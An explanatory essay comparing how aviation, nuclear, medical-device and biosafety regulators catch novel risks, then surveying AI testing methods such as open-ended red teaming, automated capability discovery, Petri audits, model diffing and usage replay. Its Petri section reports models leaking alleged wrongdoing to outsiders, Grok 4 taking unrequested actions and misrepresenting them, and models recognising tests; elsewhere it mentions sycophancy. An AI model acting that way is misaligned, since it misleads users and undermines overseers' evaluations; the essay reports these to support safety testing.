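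The main difference is that engineers know what has to happen before a reactor can release its radioactive material. AI could cause harm through software, weapons, persuasion, scientific discoveries or decisions that people hand over to it, which share no small set of physical conditions. Control over access and weights covers much of the harm that requires continued use of a model, but little of the harm that continues after the model has produced an answer. A list of AI functions is therefore further from complete than a list of reactor functions.

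The nuclear approach is still useful for what developers can control. Plants keep their pumps and instruments ready at all times because no one knows which accident will come. Under an if-then commitment, by contrast, stronger safeguards can wait until a model reaches a listed threshold. It would be safer for every frontier model to have basic monitoring, secure weights and a working way to withdraw it, even if it passes all its tests.

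Developers could also run drills, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force recommended for nuclear plants. For example, staff could have to withdraw a model without being told what was wrong with it. They would need to cut off the public, contractors, outside partners and internal agents, and the developer could time each cutoff. Anthropic's missing filters for contractors are a reason to include access routes that staff might forget.

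## How do other regulators make a review stop at something new?

A tested way to withdraw a model limits the damage once people are using it. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and biological research also try to catch unfamiliar things earlier. In each field, a design, change or experiment that differs enough from earlier ones leaves the ordinary review. The rules vary in who decides whether the difference is large enough, and in what that person stands to lose by saying it is.

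### Special conditions for aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new aircraft design against a long set of airworthiness standards. Those standards were written for known kinds of aircraft, so a new feature may have no suitable standard. Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if the FAA finds the standards inadequate or inappropriate "because of a novel or unusual design feature", it writes extra ones, known as special conditions. These must provide safety equivalent to that of the ordinary regulations, according to CustomsMobile's *Special conditions*.

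The FAA therefore has to decide whether a feature is novel or unusual, and whether that leaves a gap in the standards. If it finds a gap, the manufacturer must meet a regulation written for that design.

Cranfield Aerospace wanted to add winglets (upturned wing tips) to the Cessna 525, a small business jet, along with an active system to reduce the loads on the wing. In its *Special Conditions* for this aircraft, the FAA proposed extra rules on how the system and the structure interact. A wing that relies on such a system has to be strong enough to cope if the system fails, which is not a concern with an ordinary wing.

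Under the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* notice for the Javelin, another small jet, the special conditions would also apply to any model later added to the same certificate with the same novel feature. By contrast, the EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" AI models gives a later model a lighter review.

### How Boeing's MCAS went through review

The Boeing 737 MAX was an updated version of an aircraft that had been flying for decades. It included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without pilot input. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board and led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to NBC Bay Area.

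The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts that the FAA set up from its own staff, NASA and other countries' regulators, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Bellamy (2019) reported that the panel found Boeing's engineers had not considered MCAS, a flight-control function, "new or novel". They had some reason to think it familiar, because its high-speed settings came from Boeing's 767 tanker. But Boeing added low-speed settings during flight tests of the 737 MAX. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had not adequately evaluated the worst cases, in which a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air failed.

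MCAS relied on only one such sensor, and nobody evaluated the system as a complete, integrated function, as AVweb's *Review Panel* notes. The danger came from the combination of the tanker settings, the new settings and the sensor, so a reviewer who looked at them one at a time could have found nothing very unusual.

The FAA had the authority to decide that MCAS was novel, but it needed to know what MCAS did. The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The FAA also delegates certification work to some of a manufacturer's employees. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the agency had only "limited involvement" in overseeing MCAS, and that the Boeing employees doing this work faced "undue pressures".

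The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. The inspector general also found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

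It is hard to say whether special conditions would have prevented the accidents. Reviewers who understood MCAS might have used the ordinary standards to reject its reliance on one sensor. But declaring it novel would have given specialists a reason to examine the whole function.

### Changes to nuclear plants

Nuclear plant owners constantly replace old equipment and revise procedures. Since 1962, the US regulation 10 CFR 50.59 has let them make some of these changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. The owner compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which covers the accidents and equipment failures that engineers have analysed.

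Owners must now answer eight questions. One is whether the change could create an "accident of a different type than any previously evaluated" in that report (eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations). If any answer is yes, the owner needs a licence amendment from the NRC (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Draft Revision to Its Endorsement of Industry Guidance*, 2016). Otherwise, the owner can go ahead.

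At a nuclear plant, discovering a possible accident that the safety report doesn't cover is a reason to stop, whereas a typical AI safety framework requires no action when a danger is missing from its list.

The rule used to be stricter. The Federal Register (1999) reproduces the earlier wording, under which owners had to look for any "unreviewed safety question". NRC staff thought some of these reviews unnecessary, and NRC (1999) describes their proposals for relaxing the rule. The current regulation differs from the old one as follows:

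| Effect of the change | Old rule: approval needed if | Current rule: approval needed if |
|---|---|---|
| A known problem becomes likelier or worse | There may be any increase | The increase is more than minimal |
| Equipment could fail in a new way | The type of failure is new | The result of the failure is new |
| A new accident becomes possible | The type of accident is new | The type of accident is new |

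The middle row focuses on results rather than causes, much as symptom-based emergency procedures do. Suppose an owner replaces a pump's mechanical controller with a digital one. A software fault is a new way for the pump to stop, but if the safety report already covers a stopped pump, the result is not new. If the fault could stop every pump at once, and the report assumed that at least one would keep running, the result is new and the owner needs approval.

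Owners have not always answered these questions as the regulator expected. Thirty-five years after the rule began, Thompson (1997) told the NRC's commissioners in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* that industry practice differed from staff expectations in some areas. The uncertainty continued after the 1999 revision. The NRC endorsed guidance on the new version written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, but after a review in 2015 it wanted to clarify parts of that guidance, including the part about accidents of a different type.

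Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. Hardly any leak will count as new if an owner treats every loss of cooling water as one type of accident, but almost every change will need approval if each pipe and each size of hole is a separate type. An owner who wants to avoid delay has a reason to choose the broader description.

Small increases can also build up, as they could under the EU's code for AI models, because owners compare each change with the latest version of the safety report. But owners must keep records of their evaluations, and the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors guidance on interpreting the criteria. An inspector can therefore find out why an owner answered "no", although perhaps only after the change is in place.

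### Medical devices and their predecessors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new medical devices by comparing them with devices already legally on the market. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer chooses one of these existing devices, called a predicate, and has to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent", or as safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can sell the device.

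The evidence is often laboratory tests and a description of the device. Manufacturers of high-risk devices usually need full premarket approval instead, which requires them to show directly, typically with clinical evidence, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

A device with no suitable predicate can't use the 510(k) route. US law initially treats it as high risk, which would mean premarket approval. If its risks are low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route instead. The FDA then assesses the device on its own merits and decides what controls devices of that type need. After that, other manufacturers can use the device as a predicate.

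De Novo gives manufacturers of new devices a less demanding route to market than premarket approval. They still have an incentive to find a predicate, an existing device to compare theirs with, because a comparison usually takes less evidence. A long chain of comparisons can hide a large difference between the first device and the last, even if every step looked reasonable.

Some devices cleared by comparison have badly injured patients. RAPS (2023), a society for people who work in medical regulation, cites pelvic mesh and metal-on-metal hip implants. It also reports that in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, criticised reliance on substantial equivalence.

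Another problem is that the predicate itself may be dangerous. A manufacturer may use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) started with 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could trace the predicates of 127, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. Of those 127, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall.

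That percentage could be just as high among devices without recalls, so the researchers also compared devices that had recalled predicates with similar devices that did not. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Matching similar devices reduces the chance that the first group simply contained riskier kinds of device, but can't rule it out.

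A critic quoted by RAPS objected that a recall may result from unforeseen circumstances or a later change to the product, and so provide little evidence about the original review. Manufacturers also can't know whether a predicate will be recalled later. These are fair objections to using recalls as a measure of bad reviews. They are weaker as a defence of letting manufacturers rely on a predicate after a serious recall, because by then anyone can find out about the problem.

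FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say* describes a larger study, led by the Harvard health economist Alexander Everhart, of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers recalled about 11% of them. Devices with more predicates were somewhat more likely to be recalled, perhaps because manufacturers of unusual devices have to combine several predicates to match every feature. Devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled. Faults in an older predicate have had more time to appear, so similarity to it is better evidence of safety.

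More demanding reviews also miss problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade had serious recalls. High-risk devices can do more harm when they fail, so this doesn't mean premarket approval works worse than 510(k). But the researchers found no consistent features that would have identified the faulty devices, and they called for closer monitoring after approval.

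The FDA Law Blog argues that comparative review suits the broad range of moderate-risk devices. That seems right for a new device that closely resembles an existing one with a long, safe record. The argument is weaker if the existing device is recent or has had a serious recall, or if the comparison leaves out the feature that makes the new device dangerous.

### From lists of germs to expected effects

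For many years, US oversight of dangerous biological research depended on which germs and experiments a project involved. A 2012 policy applied to 15 agents and toxins, according to *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012). If scientists planned to make one of these more lethal or transmissible, for example, the project would go through a special review. The government could require safeguards, classify the work or stop its funding.

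A list like this is easy to apply, but an experimenter can make something dangerous from a germ that isn't on it. Lists can also reflect a narrow idea of danger. In 2022 a government advisory board proposed looking beyond germs with high fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). Covid kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it spread so widely that it caused a global disaster.

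Some risky research also escaped review for reasons unrelated to the list. A 2017 policy required a federal panel to examine the most dangerous experiments before the government funded them, but Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful. Boston University said the rules did not cover one of its controversial studies because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

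In July 2026 the government replaced these policies. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the change as a shift from lists to risk. It covers research on any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
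- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which aims for one of these outcomes, produces one or has a substantial risk of producing one. Research that could have such an outcome is "potential" gain-of-function research, and the government can fund it after a review. Research counts as "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

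The review works as follows:

1. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist decides whether the project might meet the definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
3. If a funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.
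4. An independent federal body reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.

The scientist must keep asking the same question during the research. If the work begins to look like potential gain-of-function research, the scientist should halt it and tell the agency. If the work may have become the banned kind, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

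The policy also includes checks on scientists who answer "no". An official at the institution certifies each application, and funding agencies look for risky projects that applicants have missed. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Scientists can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report an unexpected danger or deliberately give a false "no".

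Institutions that receive federal money must also evaluate their privately funded research and report any that meets the definitions. This partly closes the gap that Boston University's study exposed, but the policy still doesn't cover private laboratories without federal funding.

### The cost of a broader question

Scientists disagree about how the new policy will work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions could impede work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

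An earlier pause shows how false alarms can disrupt research. In 2025, the US government halted 40 projects as possible gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Officials also stopped some research on antibodies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that paused projects at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance.

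For nearly 50 years, NIH's biosafety guidelines have applied to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so oversight depends on the technique a study uses. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed applying the guidelines to research with "known or potential biohazards" instead, including natural germs and toxins.

Companies that make DNA to order also have to decide which requests are dangerous. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, tells them to look for any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated organism. A computer can't apply that definition without more detailed instructions. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that, under a policy issued in November 2026, a federal standards agency will maintain a list and an algorithm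 for identifying such sequences. The agency will also attack the screening systems to find weaknesses. Previously, the government relied on the companies' own assurances.

Lists therefore remain useful for applying a broader rule. Under that rule, though, a sequence can count as dangerous before anyone has listed it, which gives the agency a reason to update the list.

### What stops applicants from answering "no" by habit?

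The four systems divide the work between applicants and officials in different ways.

| System | Default outcome | Burden of proof | Who decides whether it is new? | Delay after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Ordinary standards apply | The FAA must find a gap, then the manufacturer must meet the new conditions | The FAA, with information from the manufacturer | Time to write and meet new standards |
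| Nuclear plants | The change goes ahead | The owner must justify eight "no" answers | The owner, subject to inspection | Time to get a licence amendment |
| Medical devices | No sale without clearance | The manufacturer must show similarity | The FDA, but the manufacturer proposes the predicate | Time for De Novo or premarket approval |
| Biological research | The application proceeds without special review | The scientist must confirm the answer in writing | The scientist first, then the institution and funding agency | A target of 90 days for the independent review, plus preparation |

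Medical devices have the safest default, because a manufacturer can't sell a device until the FDA agrees. But the FDA judges whether the device resembles an older one, and the default doesn't make up for a manufacturer choosing the older device that makes its product look most familiar. The nuclear test is better, because a plant's owner must compare a change with the whole safety analysis, including its assumptions.

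An independent decision-maker also needs its own sources of information. The FAA had the power to call MCAS novel, but it depended on Boeing to explain what the software did. The biology policy deals with this more directly by letting an outside body audit projects whose scientists saw no danger, which can reveal risks that reviewers would miss if they examined only the cases applicants sent them.

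Applicants also have more reason to answer "no" when an honest "yes" is very expensive. Suppose that a scientist cares only about keeping research funding. Let *D* be the funding lost by answering "yes", *q* the chance that someone catches a false "no", and *P* the penalty. Honesty is the better choice if:

*D* < *q* × *P*

Assume that auditors check 25% of "no" answers and recognise half of the false ones, and that the penalty is five years without funding. The expected penalty is then:

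0.25 × 0.5 × 60 months = 7.5 months

The scientist does better by being honest if "yes" means a three-month review, but by lying if it means losing a three-year grant to the ban. In the second case, even if auditors checked every "no", the expected penalty for lying would be 30 months, less than the 36 months lost by answering honestly. The example leaves out conscience, reputation, other legal penalties and the agencies' own checks, all of which make lying less attractive. It still shows why a question about novelty works better when "yes" leads to a review with a reasonable chance of approval, as with special conditions and De Novo.

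Penalties do less to prevent honest mistakes. Boeing's engineers may have believed that MCAS was familiar, because part of it was. A yes-or-no question lets people rely on that first impression. They would find it harder to answer by habit if they had to name the closest earlier case, list every difference, and explain why the earlier analysis still holds with all the differences combined.

They would also have to answer again whenever the design changed. Boeing added the low-speed settings during flight tests, after much of the design work, so even a careful early answer could have become wrong. The biology policy's duty to halt and report is the strongest such safeguard in the four systems because it applies to surprises during the work as well as to plans.

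## How can testers find abilities nobody thought to test for?

The US biology policy tells scientists to halt when their work becomes dangerous, but they first have to notice the danger. AI testers have the same difficulty. A preset test measures only what its designer thought to test for, so testers need other methods to find other abilities. In some, people explore a model freely. Others use a second AI model to explore it, or draw on records of how people use models already available.

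### Open-ended red teaming

Red teaming means probing a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams often look for an assigned danger, such as help with biological weapons. In open-ended red teaming, they can pursue anything that looks suspicious.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer should look for abilities nobody thought to test for. Its authors work at or with SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' safety policies.

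1. The developer sets up one team of its own staff and another of outsiders. Both need suitable expertise, enough time and good access to the model.
2. The teams search the model systematically for new hazards, without preset categories. The developer promises not to interfere with the outsiders or suppress what they find.
3. Staff sort the findings in stages and give the more serious ones a closer look.
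4. If a new danger appears severe, the developer works out how it could lead to harm and revises its risk assessment.

Their example concerns the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model that can read a long stack of scientific papers could help with a biological weapon by using facts the user supplies, even if it didn't learn them in training. A developer might overlook this by assuming that the model can use only what it learned in training. A quiz on memorised biology would miss the ability, but a tester who pasted in the papers might discover it.

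OpenAI lists the discovery of novel risks among its reasons for hiring outside testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains that human testers are useful when nobody yet has enough experience with a system to design a good benchmark. Testers' findings can become automated tests, so developers can use open-ended testing to update a checklist.

Few companies have promised to look for unexpected abilities. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve company frameworks and scored each between 0% and 10% for finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, but no company described a process for finding them. The scores cover written commitments, so a company could be doing more than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's current policy. The EU's code requires open-ended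 testing, but only for risks that a developer has already identified.

Even a well-run red team is small, and its members notice what they have been trained to notice. They may also return to their first idea without realising it, like the chess players who kept looking at the same squares.

### Using one model to test another

A model can propose far more tests than a team of people. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Each round went as follows:

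1. The scientist received a sample of earlier tasks and wrote a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
2. It checked its work for errors and adjusted the difficulty according to how easily the subject coped.
3. Software found the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discarded the new one if it was not "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempted the task several times. A program marked answers that were plainly right or wrong, and a model judged the rest.

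If the subject consistently succeeded, the system recorded a capability. If it consistently failed, the system recorded a weakness.

OpenAI's GPT-4o both invented tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks, which cost about 10 cents each. It solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic marking.

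After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was far from exhaustive. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including unusual kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

All the tasks were short text exchanges, so the experiment could not have found an ability like Astra's, which took many hours of work with software tools. The automatic judge was also least reliable on very difficult tasks, where a new ability is most likely to appear. The published discoveries mainly involve puzzles, programming and writing, so it is unclear whether the method would find a dangerous ability.

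*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) makes the search more adaptive by developing the tasks alongside the models that attempt them. When a task is suitably difficult, the system may write a related task or try something completely different. This could keep the tasks from becoming too easy as models improve, but the range of tasks still depends on what the task-writing model rates as interesting.

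### Automated audits of behaviour

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests mainly for bad tendencies, such as deception, rather than abilities. A researcher writes a "seed", a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user over many turns with the target model and simulates any tools the situation requires. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

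Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some scenarios, the target worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Anthropic already knew that models sometimes reported such wrongdoing to outsiders. By varying the scenario, its researchers learned that models sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been responding more to the familiar pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any harm.

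Reading transcripts can reveal patterns that scores alone do not. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users. The transcripts showed that this was because it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the user asked.

Petri explores freely, but only within situations that people choose. Anthropic advises people writing these situations, called seeds, to brainstorm widely and include edge cases that may matter only for future models. By January 2026 the collection had grown to 181 seeds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the guide to the current version, describes a judge that applies a consistent rubric. This makes models easier to compare, but people may never read a strange transcript that scores low on every item.

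Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic rewrote seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. The measure did not include unspoken suspicion, which could have fallen less. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that models overlooked them, which could make a model seem better behaved than it was.

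Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An add-on to Petri's third version runs tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use, which should remove more of the clues. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that Petri's results will be independent of any AI developer.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Testers who don't know what to look for can start by asking what has changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. Another model described how each pair of answers differed. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500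 other prompts.

One method found that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a change Google had not documented. That change is harmless, but the same method also caught a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, even though the harmful advice appeared in only a small share of its answers.

A fixed set of prompts can't reveal a difference between two models if none of the prompts touches on it. Google DeepMind researchers therefore built an agent that writes its own prompts. It has up to ten turns to question both models, and they instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. When the models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

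Over 50 runs on each pair of models, the agent found mostly quirks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". But the agent also found, without being told to test for it, that this model could write natural sentences with an exact number of characters, which its predecessor often failed to do.

Both teams also examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the answers to their prompts. Google DeepMind's agent reported other differences, which seemed to be real side effects of the training, so an obvious change can distract testers from the one that matters.

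Testers can also compare the internal activity of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, recorded this activity while both models processed the same text. They trained software to break it down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and reserved some features for each model. They then interpreted the features that only one model had, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed.

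Researchers comparing AI models without specifying a topic found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism. In an artificial test where they knew the right answers, their version of the method found more of the real differences than earlier versions did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They consider this worthwhile for safety work because missing a danger is worse than checking a false alarm.

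Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison could have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though they did not test this. Outsiders can use the method only if they have access to a model's internal workings. Every form of comparison also misses what the two models share, so it may not reveal a dangerous ability that the older model already had but nobody noticed.

### Learning from real use

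Users try many things that testers would not, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI test new models on old user conversations before release. They remove the older model's answer, have the new model write a replacement, and search the replacements for new kinds of misbehaviour. They also count how often each kind occurs to predict its frequency after release.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled on their predictions before looking at real use. Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. OpenAI found a correlation of 0.65 between predictions from such data and the rates in real use.

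Replay is limited because people wrote the conversations for an older model and had little reason to ask for something they thought it couldn't do. Replay is therefore better at finding new behaviour in familiar uses than at finding a new ability.

Limited release inside a company can help testers find abilities they hadn't thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for very long tasks and saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Internal use exposes fewer people to unexpected behavior than a public release does, but a model that acts on its own can still do harm from inside the company.

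After release, a developer can study how the public uses a model. Anthropic's system *Clio* (2024) does this without having people read millions of conversations. A model summarises what each user wanted and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar requests, and a model describes each group. Clio then removes very small groups and checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

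Removing small groups of conversations from Clio's results protects privacy but can hide a new danger. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives the example of a cutoff that removes groups with fewer than 50 conversations. If 30 people each had one conversation about a new way to misuse the model, their group could be removed. A developer could send small but alarming groups to a few authorised reviewers, though this would weaken privacy somewhat.

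OpenAI also uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown misbehaviour from users' reactions (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). This should work best when users object, because someone who enjoys flattery or is getting help with a crime has no reason to complain.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, let one developer learn from problems with another's model. But a report reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. The reports also usually omit how often people used the model safely, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common a problem is.

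### How much can a clean result prove?

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in a share *p* of its uses. One trial misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester who has seen nothing can turn this around and ask how high *p* could still be. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means finding the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

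(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies this rule to a model that people use ten million times.

| Trials with nothing found | Highest rate still plausible | Occurrences in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

Developers usually work near the top of this table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day.

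Jones and colleagues found a way to get more from a small test. A query that produces a safe answer today may produce a dangerous one if someone asks it a thousand times, so they estimated each query's probability of producing the dangerous answer. If that probability is *p*ᵢ for query *i*, the chance of at least one dangerous answer across *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A few unusually risky queries often account for much of the danger. Researchers measured how the highest probabilities of a harmful behaviour rose as they examined more queries, then extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they had to name the behaviour before they could measure its probability, so the method can't forecast a danger nobody has thought of.

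The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand small variations on one question provide much less information than 3,000 different conversations. The rule is even less reliable against attackers, who don't use a model at random. Once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can repeat it.

### Seeing a danger without recognising it

A more basic flaw in the calculation is that it counts a behaviour as found whenever it occurs in front of a tester, even if the tester doesn't realise it is dangerous. A tester who knew nothing about cryptography could watch a model derive an attack on lattice encryption and not recognise it as an attack.

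If testers recognise a dangerous behaviour with probability *r* when they see it, a clean record limits only the rate at which they would notice it, *p* × *r*. The limit on the behaviour itself becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

With 3,000 trials and a 10% chance of recognition, the behaviour could still occur in 1% of uses, or 100,000 times in ten million. If nobody would recognise the behaviour, *r* is zero and no number of trials can set an upper limit on the rate.

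A developer can raise *r* for a listed danger by writing clear marking instructions and hiring the right specialists, but nobody knows which specialists to hire for an unlisted one. Automated methods can increase *n* enormously, but a judge model has its own value of *r*, and Lu and colleagues' judge did worst on the hardest tasks.

Dividing the same effort among people with different backgrounds may therefore be better than having one team run more trials. A developer could also have people from several fields read a random sample of transcripts, including ones the automated judge labeled harmless, to get some idea of what the judge misses.

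### Can developers forecast new abilities?

Testers would have an easier job if they could predict which abilities the next model will have. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, tests of current models provide little warning about what larger future models can do.

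Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *q*^10.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
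| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who recorded only whether a model completed whole tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden leap, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that smoother measures removed the jump for some of the abilities Wei's team had identified. It also reports another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at following instructions and learning from examples in a prompt, which helps them with many tasks at once.

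Other researchers still think some changes are truly abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and compares them with the GPT series. As the GPT models grew, their average error in predicting text fell smoothly, but their performance in arithmetic and translation jumped. The parallel is suggestive, but small models may not develop as frontier models do, and Schaeffer's objection could apply to the jumps in the GPT models.

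Researchers still disagreed in October 2026 about whether these abilities appear suddenly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Both sides accept that overall prediction error falls smoothly with scale and that pass-or-fail scores can jump, but they disagree about whether a jump reflects a change inside the model or only the choice of measure.

For safety, the pass-or-fail result often matters most, because an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a bank has not broken in. Smooth measures can still provide a warning, since testers who track each step can see progress before the whole attack works. But testers have to choose which attack to track, so even if Schaeffer's team is entirely right, smooth measures don't help with an ability that nobody is measuring.

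*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays the observation that developers can predict a larger model will be better in general, but can't determine in advance which abilities will appear or when. Developers also see progress in steps because they test a limited number of models. Anthropic described "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores with Claude Mythos Preview. Steady improvement during training could produce such a leap between releases.

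Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training, so that its abilities change less between tests. An unusually large rise in scores on general benchmarks is also a good reason to spend more time on open-ended testing, even though testers can't tell from the scores where to look.

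## How could an AI release review flag novelty, and at what cost?

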